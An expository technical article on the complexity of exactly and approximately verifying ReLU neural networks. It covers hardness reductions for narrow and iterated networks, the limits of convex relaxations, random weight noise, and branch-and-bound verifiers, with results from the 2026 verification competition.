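Most numbers in [0,1] have a 0 or a 2 among their first n base-4 digits. On such an input, the clause network could output 0 even if the formula is unsatisfiable. Bournez and colleagues detect these inputs with the map

- F(x) = 4x − 1 if ¼ ≤ x < ½,
- F(x) = 4x − 3 if ¾ ≤ x ≤ 1,
- F(x) = 1 for all other x in [0,1].

F removes a leading 1 or 3 and sends all other numbers to 1, where they stay because F(1) = 1. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly at the 2^n codes. With n = 2, 7/16 goes to ¾ and then to 0, while 0.4 goes to 0.6 and then to 1. Each further application replaces every zero with two nearby zeros, so the network can test for all 2^n codes by repeating one small block n times.

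F jumps at ¼ and ¾, so a ReLU network can't compute it exactly. The network uses a continuous version that falls from 1 to 0 over a short interval of length τ just before each jump. This creates false zeros. For instance, the network maps ¼ − τ/4 to ¼ and then to 0, although ¼ − τ/4 is not a two-digit code. All false zeros lie within τ of a code with at most n digits, so they can be repaired.

The complete network has four stages.

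1. Apply the continuous version of F to x n times, and keep the result as an error e.
2. Build a new code from the first n digits of x. If one of the digits is 0, replace it and all later digits by 1.
3. Check the clauses on the new code.
4. Count the false clauses from the digits of p, and output this number plus e.

The network needs a separate neuron for the error in every layer while it checks the clauses, which raises the width from 3 to 4. Bournez and colleagues considered avoiding this extra neuron by starting p at e instead of 0, but that fails for some inputs near codes whose next digit would be 2. The width-3 case therefore remains open for inputs in [0,1].

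If an assignment satisfies the formula, its code gives output 0. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is at least ½ for every x in [0,1]. This lower bound is immediate when e is at least ½. For smaller e, there are two cases.

- If the first n digits of x are all 1 or 3 and x avoids the steep parts of F, the second stage produces an exact code. At least one clause is false, so the output is at least 1.
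- If x reaches a steep part of F, it lies within τ of a shorter code, and the second stage may produce a number that is slightly off. With n = 2, it turns ¼ − τ/4 into 5/16 exactly, but ¾ − τ/4 into 13/16 − τ/2.

Later layers can magnify the deviation in the second case. Bournez and colleagues bound the slope of the clause stage by 4^(2mn) and that of the counter by 4^(m²+1). They choose

τ = 4^(−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)),

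which keeps the final deviation below 1/16, so the output is still at least 15/16. (The proof says that one digit-reading block has a slope of at most 16, although it can reach 32. The bound for the whole clause stage holds anyway once there are at least two blocks.)

We can again read the result as a statement about local robustness. We label x "high" if f(x) > ¼ and "low" otherwise. At x = ½ the error is 1, so the label is "high". The label stays the same within distance ½ of this point exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

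### The running time that SH excludes at width 4

The running time that SH excludes depends on the size of the network. The clause stage reads n digits for each of m clauses, using a fixed number of layers per digit. The other stages add O(n + m) layers. The network therefore has O(mn) layers and H = O(mn) hidden neurons. Since mn is at most s²/4, the blow-up exponent is b = 2.

The weights also take up space. Moving a digit to the end of x requires the weight 4^(−n), which has about 2n bits, and the network does this mn times. The slope 1/τ takes O(m² + mn) bits, and the network uses it in each of the n copies of F. Both totals are O(s³), and so is N. (Bournez and colleagues give the length of τ as O(mn) bits, which is correct only if m is at most proportional to n.)

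If SH holds, the exponent transfer theorem of Brunner and colleagues rules out the following running times, the first two even when multiplied by a polynomial in N.

| Hard networks | b | Excluded by SH |
|---|---|---|
| one hidden layer, unlimited width, measured in H | 1 | 2^(O(H^(1−ε))) |
| width 4, one input, measured in H | 2 | 2^(O(H^(½−ε))) |
| width 4, one input, measured in N | 3 | 2^(O(N^(⅓−ε))) |

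Before its refutation, ETH excluded 2^(o(√H)) for width 4, because sparsification reduces m to O(n).

The best known general method is still to list the linear pieces. With one input, each layer of four neurons can split an interval into at most five pieces, so a width-4 network with H hidden neurons, and therefore H/4 hidden layers, has at most 5^(H/4), or about 2^(0.58H), pieces. For H = 1,000, the exponent is about 580, while the √H in the lower bound's exponent is about 32. The gap between the lower bound and the best algorithm is therefore much larger for width 4 than for wide networks.

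This reduction can't close the gap, because when m is proportional to n, an algorithm could read the formula off the weights and try all 2^n assignments in 2^(O(√H)) steps. A stronger bound would need a reduction that produces fewer layers.

### A stronger bound at a larger fixed width

Most of the layers only rotate digits, because a clause contains at most three variables but the network has to read all n digits to reach them. With more registers, we can avoid this by sorting. The derivation below is new and unpublished.

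A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Two registers can represent the tape, with one holding the symbols to the left of the current position and the other holding the rest. A fixed number of registers can therefore simulate a machine with several tapes, using a fixed number of layers per step. We use such a machine to check the formula.

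1. The input x gives a truth value for every occurrence of a literal, instead of one for every variable.
2. The machine checks that each clause contains a true literal, and writes a record for each occurrence with its variable's number and value.
3. It sorts the records by variable number. Merge sort needs about log s passes over a list of O(s log s) symbols.
4. It checks that neighboring records for the same variable have the same value.

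An additional register records any digit of x other than 1 or 3. The whole check takes s times a power of log s steps, and H is the same size up to a constant factor. The blow-up exponent is therefore b = 1, so for some fixed width, SH rules out 2^(O(H^(1−ε))) time, as it does for wide networks. The square root in the bound for width 4 may thus be a limitation of the proof. Simulating the sorting machine with a single tape wouldn't remove the square root, because the standard simulation squares the number of steps.

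### Running the same narrow network repeatedly

Some systems use the same network many times, such as a controller that chooses a new action at every time step. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026), a follow-up from a month later, studies width-4 networks whose four outputs become the next four inputs. The problem is to decide whether some starting point in a given region leads to a forbidden region within T runs.

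| Limit on the number of runs | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T in unary, as a string of T symbols | NP-complete |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete |
| no limit | undecidable |

A limit T of one million takes a million symbols to write in unary but only 20 in binary. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore simulate all T runs if T is given in unary, but not if it is given in binary. NEXP is the counterpart of NP for certificates of exponential length that can be checked in exponential time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

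The last two rows don't depend on any unproved conjecture. NEXP contains problems that provably need exponential time, and they all reduce to the binary version, so for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves the binary version in time 2^(N^c). The refutation of ETH doesn't affect this bound, and neither would a proof that P = NP. The bound doesn't apply to an ordinary network, though, because writing out T copies of the repeated network would make the instance exponentially longer.

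The proof simulates a single-tape Turing machine. The first register holds the tape to the left of the machine's position. The second holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, the third holds intermediate results, and the fourth records errors. If the machine reads a digit other than 1 or 3, the fourth register becomes positive and never decreases. For example, ⅛ is 0.02 in base 4, so its first digit after the point is 0. On this input, the fourth register rises to ½ in the first run and stays at least that high. The forbidden region requires the fourth register to be 0, so this input can't reach it.

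The simulation has to be exact because each move along the tape multiplies a register by 4, so an error of size r grows to about 4^k · r after k moves. A fixed network that only approximated the machine would eventually go wrong, which matters because the results in the last two rows of the table require exponentially many or unlimited runs.

At width 1, the question is easy when T is written in unary. A continuous function maps an interval to an interval, so a verifier can track its endpoints from one run to the next.

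The follow-up also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid and GELU. Whether exact verification is decidable for some of these functions depends on unproved conjectures. Bournez and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. They show that this version is NP-complete at width 6. Four neurons approximately copy the registers, and the other two approximate a ReLU.

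The proof requires a ReLU network whose safe and forbidden outputs differ by at least a fixed amount. Bournez and colleagues state that their Turing machine network has this property but don't prove it in detail. The error register doesn't guarantee this gap, since an input just outside a valid interval can produce an arbitrarily small error at first. The October network for 3-SAT is a safer starting point because its smallest output is either 0 or at least ½.

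### What bounded precision would change

The hard narrow networks require extreme precision. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the code x has 200 bits, while the 53 significant bits of a double-precision number can hold the codes of only 26 variables. The steep parts of F are far more demanding. Their length is

τ = 4^(−240,602),

or about 10^(−144,857), and their slope is 1/τ. Even for two variables and two clauses, τ is 4^(−20), or about 10^(−12). In the wide 3-SAT network, no weight is larger than 2.

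The problem stays NP-hard even if the size of each weight is limited. A network can produce the same slope with small weights by multiplying a number by 4 in each of many successive layers. This increases the number of layers to O(s³), which is still polynomial in s, but it lowers the exponent of H in the lower bound from about ½ to about ⅓.

Limiting the number of bits in the input has a much larger effect. If x has B bits, a verifier can run the network on all 2^B inputs, which takes polynomial time when B is proportional to log N. About 1.07 billion single-precision numbers lie between 0 and 1, so checking them all takes about 18 minutes at a million runs per second. In double precision there are about 4.6 × 10^18 such numbers, and checking them all would take 146 years even at a billion runs per second. This method checks the network as the computer runs it, with rounding, so the result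 can differ from the answer for the exact network, which the theorems are about.

Bounded precision also makes the repeated version decidable. Four registers of B bits can hold at most 2^(4B) combinations of values. After that many runs, the network must have returned to an earlier combination, so a verifier can stop.

One could also forbid the network from increasing the distance between any two inputs. It could then no longer multiply a register by 4 to expose the next digit. Bournez and colleagues expect this restriction to make the repeated version easier than NEXP, but they have no proof.

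For wide networks, bounded precision doesn't help in the same way, because even one bit for each of the n inputs leaves 2^n combinations to check.

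## Does an approximate answer or random noise in the weights make verification easy?

Under assumptions that the refutation of ETH leaves open, neither allowing approximate answers nor adding random noise to the weights makes verification easy for every network. The hard networks so far have carefully chosen weights, and the verifier has to answer exactly. A user might instead accept an estimate, such as a robust radius that is correct within a factor of two. Noisy weights might also make a network easier to verify than the worst cases.

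### Approximating the robust radius

Let r₀ be the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. An approximation algorithm with ratio α returns a radius r with r ≤ r₀ ≤ αr. No input closer than r has a different label, and r is too small by a factor of at most α. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln H for the Manhattan distance, where H is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln H is about 9.2.

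Their reduction starts from Set Cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every element. Approximating the smallest number of sets within (1 − o(1)) times the logarithm of the number of elements is NP-hard. The network has one input per set, which is 1 if the set is chosen and 0 if not, and one hidden neuron per element, which checks whether some chosen set contains that element. The starting input is all zeros, so no sets are chosen. The label changes only when the chosen sets cover every element, so the smallest Manhattan distance to an input with a different label is the size of the smallest cover.

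This argument works for Boolean inputs, but real inputs can choose half a set. For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, a cover needs two sets, while choosing half of each seems to cover everything at a distance of only 1.5. The charge for non-Boolean inputs in the 3-SAT network also solves this problem. Let δ_j be the distance from x_j to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let the label change when

Σ_i max(0, 1 − sum of x_j over the sets containing i) + Σ_j δ_j < ½.

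As with 3-SAT, rounding any such input gives a valid cover, and rounding changes the distance from the origin by less than ½. If the smallest cover has t sets, r₀ is therefore between t − ½ and t. (This simplified version needs extra neurons for the charges, so it excludes only some constant multiple of ln H.)

Weng and colleagues also stated that, under ETH, no algorithm achieves their ratio in time 2^(o(H^c)), where c is some constant between 0 and 1. SH can replace ETH here. For a fixed ratio such as 0.99 ln H, the hardness proof contains a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT with some blow-up exponent b, so SH rules out algorithms that run in time 2^(O(H^(1/b − ε))). Weng and colleagues did not specify c, so the new bound has the same form as the old one.

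The clique network gives a much stronger result, which appears to be new. If the graph has the required clique, some point within distance M of the origin, in the maximum norm, has a different label from the origin. Otherwise, all points have the same label. We can make the radius r₀ finite in both cases by adding K · max(0, x₁ − R) to the output, with R much larger than M. Without a clique, r₀ is then between R and R + 1. An algorithm that approximates the radius within any ratio below R/M could therefore tell the two cases apart. We can make R/M a million or even 2^H, which adds only about H bits to the network. Approximating the radius within such a ratio is thus NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer.

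### Approximating the maximum and the Lipschitz constant

Estimating a network's largest output is also hard. Froese and colleagues proved that approximating the maximum over a polyhedron within any multiplicative factor is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d. Froese, Grillo and Skutella had already shown NP-hardness in a 2024 paper. For one hidden layer, the proof again subtracts K − 1 from the output of the clique network. The maximum is then positive only if the clique exists, so the sign of even a very poor approximation shows whether it does.

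The theorem depends on where zero lies. Before the subtraction, the two possible maxima are K and at most K − 1, and the ratio K/(K − 1) is close to 1 for large K. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every estimate of a large positive maximum must be poor.

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. For a ReLU network, L is the steepest slope in any of its linear regions. If the output for an input is γ away from the threshold where the label changes, the label can't change within distance γ/L of that input, so a good upper bound on L gives a certified radius.

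With two or more hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant L within any factor is hard. Froese and colleagues again use the network max(0, f), where f is the output of a hard network. Its Lipschitz constant is 0 if f is never positive and greater than 0 otherwise, so any multiplicative approximation of L determines whether f is ever positive.

They prove that computing L exactly is hard for networks with one hidden layer. They add an input y to the clique network and replace every x_c by x_c + Ky. Each of the K terms in the output can then contribute a slope of at most 8K in the direction of y. If there is a clique, all K terms rise together just below its codes, and the slope is 8K². Without a clique, at least one term is flat at every point, so L is at most 8(K + 1)(K − 1) = 8K² − 8. For k = 3 colors, K = 6, so the slope is 288 with a clique and L is at most 280 without one. When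 K is large, this gap is too small to rule out good approximations.

| Task | Hidden layers | No polynomial-time algorithm if | Not FPT in d if | Assumption that now excludes F(d) · N^(o(d)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, within any factor | 1 or more | P ≠ NP | FPT ≠ W[ℓ−1] | k × k Clique Hypothesis |
| Lipschitz constant, exactly | 1 or more | P ≠ NP | FPT ≠ W[ℓ−1] | k × k Clique Hypothesis |
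| Lipschitz constant, within any factor | 2 or more | P ≠ NP | FPT ≠ W[ℓ−2] | k × k Clique Hypothesis |

Only the results in the last column originally relied on ETH. If the number of layers is unlimited, approximating the maximum or the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard even for a single input.

### Networks whose Lipschitz constant is easier to find

In an input-convex network, all weights after the first hidden layer are non-negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. For the Manhattan distance, L is the largest partial derivative in absolute value. Froese and colleagues find it with 2d linear programs, one for each input and sign. For the maximum norm, L is the largest sum of the absolute partial derivatives, and finding it takes one linear program for each of the 2^d combinations of signs. The maximum-norm problem is therefore FPT in d, but slow when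 there are many inputs. With 10 inputs, the Manhattan distance takes 20 linear programs and the maximum norm takes 1,024. With 784 inputs, they take 1,568 and about 10^236.

Convexity also makes it easy to check that f stays above a limit, because a linear program can then minimize f. Checking that f stays below a limit remains NP-hard. For example, if f is the sum of |x_i − x_j| over the edges of a graph, its maximum over the cube is the largest possible number of edges between two groups of vertices, and finding it is the NP-hard problem Max-Cut. The maximum is easy to estimate within a factor of two, however, because assigning each vertex to a group at random separates the endpoints of half the edges on average.

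When the number of inputs d is small, approximation can be much easier than exact computation. If a network has one hidden layer, no biases and only positive output weights, L is the largest norm of any point in a zonotope. Several groups showed in 2026 that finding L exactly is W[1]-hard in d for norms such as the Euclidean one. But Vladimir Shenmaier's 2018 algorithm comes within a fraction ε of the answer, with probability at least 1 − 1/e, and its running time is (1 + 2/ε)^d times a polynomial. For three inputs and ε = 0.1, the first factor is 9,261, however wide the network is. Froese and colleagues describe another method, which replaces the hidden layer with one that has only about d log d / ε² neurons and nearly the same zonotope. It then lists the new zonotope's corners.

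Compressing the layer doesn't solve verification when the output weights have both signs. The output is then a difference A − B of two sums, and a 1% error in each sum can be far larger than the difference.

Cao and coauthors, one of the 2026 groups, also give a deterministic approximation algorithm. Assuming ETH, they ruled out any algorithm whose running time depends on ε only as (1/ε)^(o(d)). This bound now needs another premise. The k × k Clique Hypothesis would support it if the reduction starts from a clique problem with k proportional to d, as such reductions often do.

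### What convex relaxations give up

Many practical tools accept a different compromise. They replace the set of values a network can produce by a larger convex set, over which a linear program can optimize quickly. Suppose a neuron computes h = max(0, z), and z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The triangle relaxation replaces this equation by

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

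These inequalities describe the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the neuron. The relaxation is sound because it never excludes a value that the network can produce, so if no point in the larger set violates the property, the network can't violate it either. But the method is incomplete, because a violation in the larger set may not correspond to any real input.

For example, the relaxation overestimates the maximum of max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, which is 1. Since z = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, the relaxation allows the ReLU output h to be as large as (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. At (1, 1) this is ½, so the upper bound is 1 + ½ = 1.5. Interval bound propagation bounds the two terms separately and gives 2.

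For the 3-SAT network with one hidden layer, the triangle relaxation lets the output of each variable's neuron, max(0, 2x_i − 1), rise to x_i, which cancels the penalty for non-Boolean inputs. The relaxed minimum is then 0, at (½, …, ½), for every formula whose clauses all have at least two literals. The relaxation therefore never confirms robustness for such a formula, even when the formula is unsatisfiable.

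In 2019 Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of tools, all of which relax each neuron separately, can't give better bounds than the optimal relaxation of this type. For ReLUs that relaxation is the triangle, and switching to the dual optimization problem doesn't help. They computed the optimal relaxation's bound on a cluster, using more than 22 years of processor time.

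For ten images of handwritten digits, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which an attack found a counterexample, except for networks trained to suit the relaxation. Another test measured the share of images whose label an attacker could change. For a normally trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a maximum change of 0.03 per pixel, the attack succeeded on 20.4% of images. The best relaxation gave an upper bound of 65.7%, compared with 75.9% for a faster method. An exact verifier with a time limit of one hour per image lowered the upper bound to 48.7%, so much of the gap came from the relaxation rather than a weak attack.

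### Relaxing many neurons together

A relaxation can give tighter bounds by treating several neurons jointly. In the example above, the inequality h ≤ 1 − x₂ holds throughout the square but isn't part of the triangle. Adding it gives the exact bound, h + x₂ ≤ 1. For a network with one hidden layer, the smallest convex set that describes all its neurons together always gives exact bounds. No polynomial-time algorithm can always compute these bounds unless P = NP, because verification is NP-hard even for such networks.

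With two hidden layers, even this relaxation can fail if it treats the layers one at a time. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

- u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. But no input produces u = (1, 1), because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive. The true minimum of the output is 1. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as we like.

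Treating several layers together doesn't remove the problem. Mao and colleagues insert layers between the two halves of the network that pass their inputs on unchanged. If a relaxation covers a fixed fraction of the layers at once, even 99%, enough extra layers prevent it from connecting the two halves. Only a relaxation that covers the whole network is always exact. These results don't rely on P ≠ NP, ETH or any other unproved conjecture.

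Mao and colleagues also give two ways to restore completeness. One is to rewrite the network. They prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. Their rewriting adds a polynomial number of neurons, which carry the input forward. In the example above, copying the input would not be enough, because u = (1, 1) with x = (−1, 0) is still the midpoint of two possible combinations. The later layers would also have to change. We also can't infer much about running time from the existence of an equivalent network. For example, two extra neurons that clip the output to its true range would make the bounds exact, but we would have to know the range already. Computing the relaxation on the rewritten network may itself be intractable.

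The other way is to divide the input region into convex pieces. The bounds are exact if each piece stays convex as it passes through the layers. A verifier needs at most one piece per activation pattern, whereas with single-neuron relaxations it needs at least that many. For max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square, the joint relaxation needs no division. Interval bounds never become exact, no matter how finely we divide the square. On the piece with both inputs between 0.99 and 1, for example, they give a maximum of 1.01. The number of pieces can still be exponential in the worst case, and finding them can also take a lot of computation.

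### Random noise and the simplex method

The simplex method solves most linear programs quickly but takes exponential time on some specially constructed ones. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this in 2004 with smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the linear program, random noise changes each number slightly, and we average the running time over the noise. For a version of the simplex method, this average is polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The slow cases are therefore rare, and a small random change to one almost always makes it fast to solve.

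Hard ReLU networks might be equally fragile. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (July 2026), Soltanalian studied the following kind of noise.

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and bias.
2. Round each result to a multiple of 2^(−B), where B is the number of bits the original numbers need.
3. Replace results above 2 by 2 and results below −2 by −2.

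The noise doesn't change the input region, the output limit or the missing connections. By the theorem, if an exact verifier has expected running time polynomial in the network size, B and 1/σ for every original network, then NP ⊆ BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Most researchers believe that NP is not contained in BPP. The October algorithms for 3-SAT take far longer than polynomial time, so the refutation of ETH doesn't affect this assumption.

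The theorem already holds for σ = 2^(−11), about 0.0005, and for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons have at most three inputs. Before the noise is added, all the networks' weights and biases lie between −1 and 1.

### Why the answer survives the noise

If the outputs for the two possible answers differ only slightly, noise in thousands of weights can hide the difference. Soltanalian therefore starts from a version of 3-SAT with a large gap. By a 2001 theorem of Johan Håstad, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses.

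The network uses four neurons per clause. Its output equals (m − G(x))/3, where

G(x) = Σ_C max(0, 1 − sum of the literal values in C) + Σ_i d_i · min(x_i, 1 − x_i),

and d_i is the number of times variable i occurs in the formula. This is the function g from the 3-SAT reduction, except that it charges a variable once per occurrence. The change matters when an assignment violates many clauses. After rounding x, each false clause contributes at least 1 minus the distances δ_i of its variables, and the charges now pay for every one of those distances. G(x) is therefore at least the number of false clauses, not just at least 1.

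The maximum output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3m if every assignment violates a tenth of the clauses. A limit of 19m/60 leaves a margin of m/60 on either side. The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m. Soltanalian bounds how much a change in each weight or bias can move the output, and these bounds add up to at most 23m. Since the average size of a Gaussian change is about 0.8σ, the noise moves the output by at most about 18.4σm on average. For σ = 2^(−11) this is 0.009m, which is less than the margin of 0.0167m. The total effect of the noise is rarely far from its average, so the noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

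A fast verifier would thus give a randomized algorithm for SAT. We build the network, add the noise ourselves, and run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. The verifier fails to finish in that time with probability at most 1/100, and the noise rarely changes the answer.

The theorem's main strength is that its noise level is fixed. Smoothed analysis normally lets the running time grow polynomially in 1/σ, and hardness under much weaker noise is enough to exclude a verifier with such an expected running time. The original 3-SAT network already gives this weaker result. Its gap is 1 whatever its size, and after some rescaling of its weights, it tolerates noise of about 1 divided by a polynomial in s.

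We can also derive a running-time bound that Soltanalian does not state. A theorem by Irit Dinur turns any 3-SAT formula of size s into one with a constant gap and size s times a power of log s, so the blow-up exponent is 1. The gap is smaller than a tenth, so the tolerated noise is a smaller constant too. At that noise level, the randomized version of SH rules out an expected running time of 2^(O(H^(1−ε))) times a polynomial in N.

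### Where the theorem stops applying

The calculation fails once the average effect of the noise exceeds the margin, at about σ = 0.0009, which is less than twice the level in the theorem. Using Håstad's result, which allows a gap of nearly an eighth instead of a tenth, would raise the limit only to about 0.0011.

The hard networks may tolerate more noise than the proof guarantees, because the proof assumes that all changes push the output in the worst direction. Soltanalian tested this on blocks of eight clauses, each with 32 neurons. At σ = 0.042, the correct answer survived the noise in 69.5% of cases for one block and in 99.1% for 128 blocks together. At σ = 0.063, the noise shifted the maximum systematically, and adding blocks no longer brought the rate close to 100%. The proof doesn't apply to these noisier networks because their answers no longer solve the original formula, but that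 doesn't make them easy to verify.

The result also depends on which numbers receive noise. In a fully connected layer, noise would turn the zero weights into small nonzero ones. Each neuron would then have n noisy weights instead of at most three, and the same argument would work only for noise up to the order of 1/n. This still rules out a verifier with expected time polynomial in 1/σ, but it does not rule out a fast verifier at a fixed noise level.

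The theorem doesn't cover the hard networks with few inputs or small width. The width-4 network uses weights as small as 4^(−n), which noise of any fixed size would overwrite, so narrow networks could become easier under noise. Soltanalian also leaves open whether verification is fast for trained networks, since the theorem lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added.

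## Judging a hardness claim against what complete verifiers achieve

The lower bounds concern the hardest networks of each size, but people usually want to verify one particular trained network. In a competition held in July 2026, the best complete verifier solved 94% of 3,373 instances, some of which involved a network with 138 million parameters. This result is consistent with the lower bounds. Verifiers can often decide an instance after examining a tiny fraction of the activation patterns, but no theorem guarantees that they always can.

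### How branch and bound works

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound to check that an output f stays at or below a limit on an input region.

1. Bound each neuron's weighted sum z over the region. If z is never negative, replace the neuron by z. If z is never positive, replace it by 0. These neurons are stable.
2. Relax the unstable neurons, for example with the triangle relaxation, and compute an upper bound on f. If it doesn't exceed the limit, this region is finished.
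3. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the relaxed f is largest. If the true output exceeds the limit, this input is a counterexample.
4. If it doesn't, choose an unstable neuron and split the region into a part with z ≥ 0 and a part with z ≤ 0. Repeat all the steps for each part.

Let u be the number of neurons that are unstable before any splitting. After at most u splits along any branch, the network is linear on the remaining part of the input region, and a linear program gives the exact maximum there. The search has at most 2^u final cases, however many stable neurons the network has. A verifier must also treat a neuron as unstable if its bounds are too loose to prove it stable, so tighter bounds reduce u and also end the search earlier.

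*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states this worst case as a lower bound of Ω(2^u) subproblems for exact verifiers that distinguish activation pieces. The bound covers only such verifiers, unlike the bounds from SH, which apply to every algorithm.

### An example with three unstable neurons

Take two inputs between −1 and 1, and four hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
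- h₄ = max(0, x₂ − 2)

The output f is their sum, and we want to prove that f ≤ 3.5. Since x₂ − 2 is at most −1, h₄ is always 0. The other three neurons are unstable, and the triangle relaxation gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2, h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 and h₃ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/4.

The sum of these bounds is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 4, which is too high to prove the property. The true output there is 3, so (1, 1) isn't a counterexample either, and the verifier has to split.

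| Part of the square | Unstable neurons | Upper bound on f | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of it | h₁, h₂, h₃ | 4 | split on h₁ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | h₂ | 2 | finished |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | h₂, h₃ | 4 | split on h₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | h₃ | 3 | finished |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | h₃ | 3 | finished |

Splitting on h₁ also makes h₃ stable in the part where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, because x₁ + x₂ − 1 is negative there. Checking three final cases proves the property. Four neurons have 16 conceivable activation patterns, but only six occur on full-dimensional regions of the square.

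The number of splits also depends on the property. Proving f ≤ 4.5 takes no splits, because the verifier's first upper bound is at most 4.5. Disproving f ≤ 2.5 takes none either, because (1, 1) is a counterexample.

If a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. The verifier PyRAT does this for small problems and splits neurons in larger ReLU networks.

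### Results from the 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025, and the regular track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Eleven teams entered in 2026, and the results cover 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

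The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples. It passes linear upper and lower bounds through the layers, which a graphics processor can do quickly, instead of solving a linear program for every case. It tightens the bounds by gradient ascent and takes the splits into account. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved instances. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not compete, although its team had contributed a benchmark.

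| Benchmark | Networks | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 128 neurons, 30 inputs | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| TLLVerifyBench | up to 67 million parameters, 2 inputs | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters, 9,408 inputs | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
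| CORA | 7 layers of 250 neurons, 784 or 3,072 inputs | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, 3,072 inputs | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | binarized, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Challenging Certified Training | image classifiers trained for robustness | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Early verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs didn't finish. In 2026, three tools solved every instance within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them. The networks, including their number of neurons, hadn't changed.

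Network size is a poor guide to difficulty in this table. The safeNLP networks have one hidden layer and about 3.4 × 10^38 conceivable activation patterns, yet α,β-CROWN solved each instance within 20 seconds. It also solved every instance for the largest network, VGGNet16, though some of these allow only a single pixel to change. It did worst on the much smaller binarized traffic-sign networks in the last row, where it found 36 counterexamples but neither it nor any other tool proved a property.

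Proving a property usually takes more work than finding a counterexample. The organizers included a baseline, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many as the winner.

A timeout may also be due to a weakness in the tool rather than the hardness of the instance. In the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Vibecheck took 4.2 seconds to find a counterexample that α,β-CROWN missed. On another instance, α,β-CROWN found one in 17 seconds and Vibecheck did not.

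The overall figure of 94% doesn't estimate how many trained networks are easy to verify. Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, and without them the share is 91%. The benchmarks' designers also select for difficulty. In CIFAR-100, for example, they left out images that a basic bound-propagation method could verify.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) shows how strongly training affects verification time. The networks classify handwritten digits, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1. The verifier adds a binary variable for each neuron it can't prove stable.

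| Network and training | ReLU neurons | Possibly unstable | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 (2.5%) | 3.5 seconds |
| small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 (11%) | 136 seconds |
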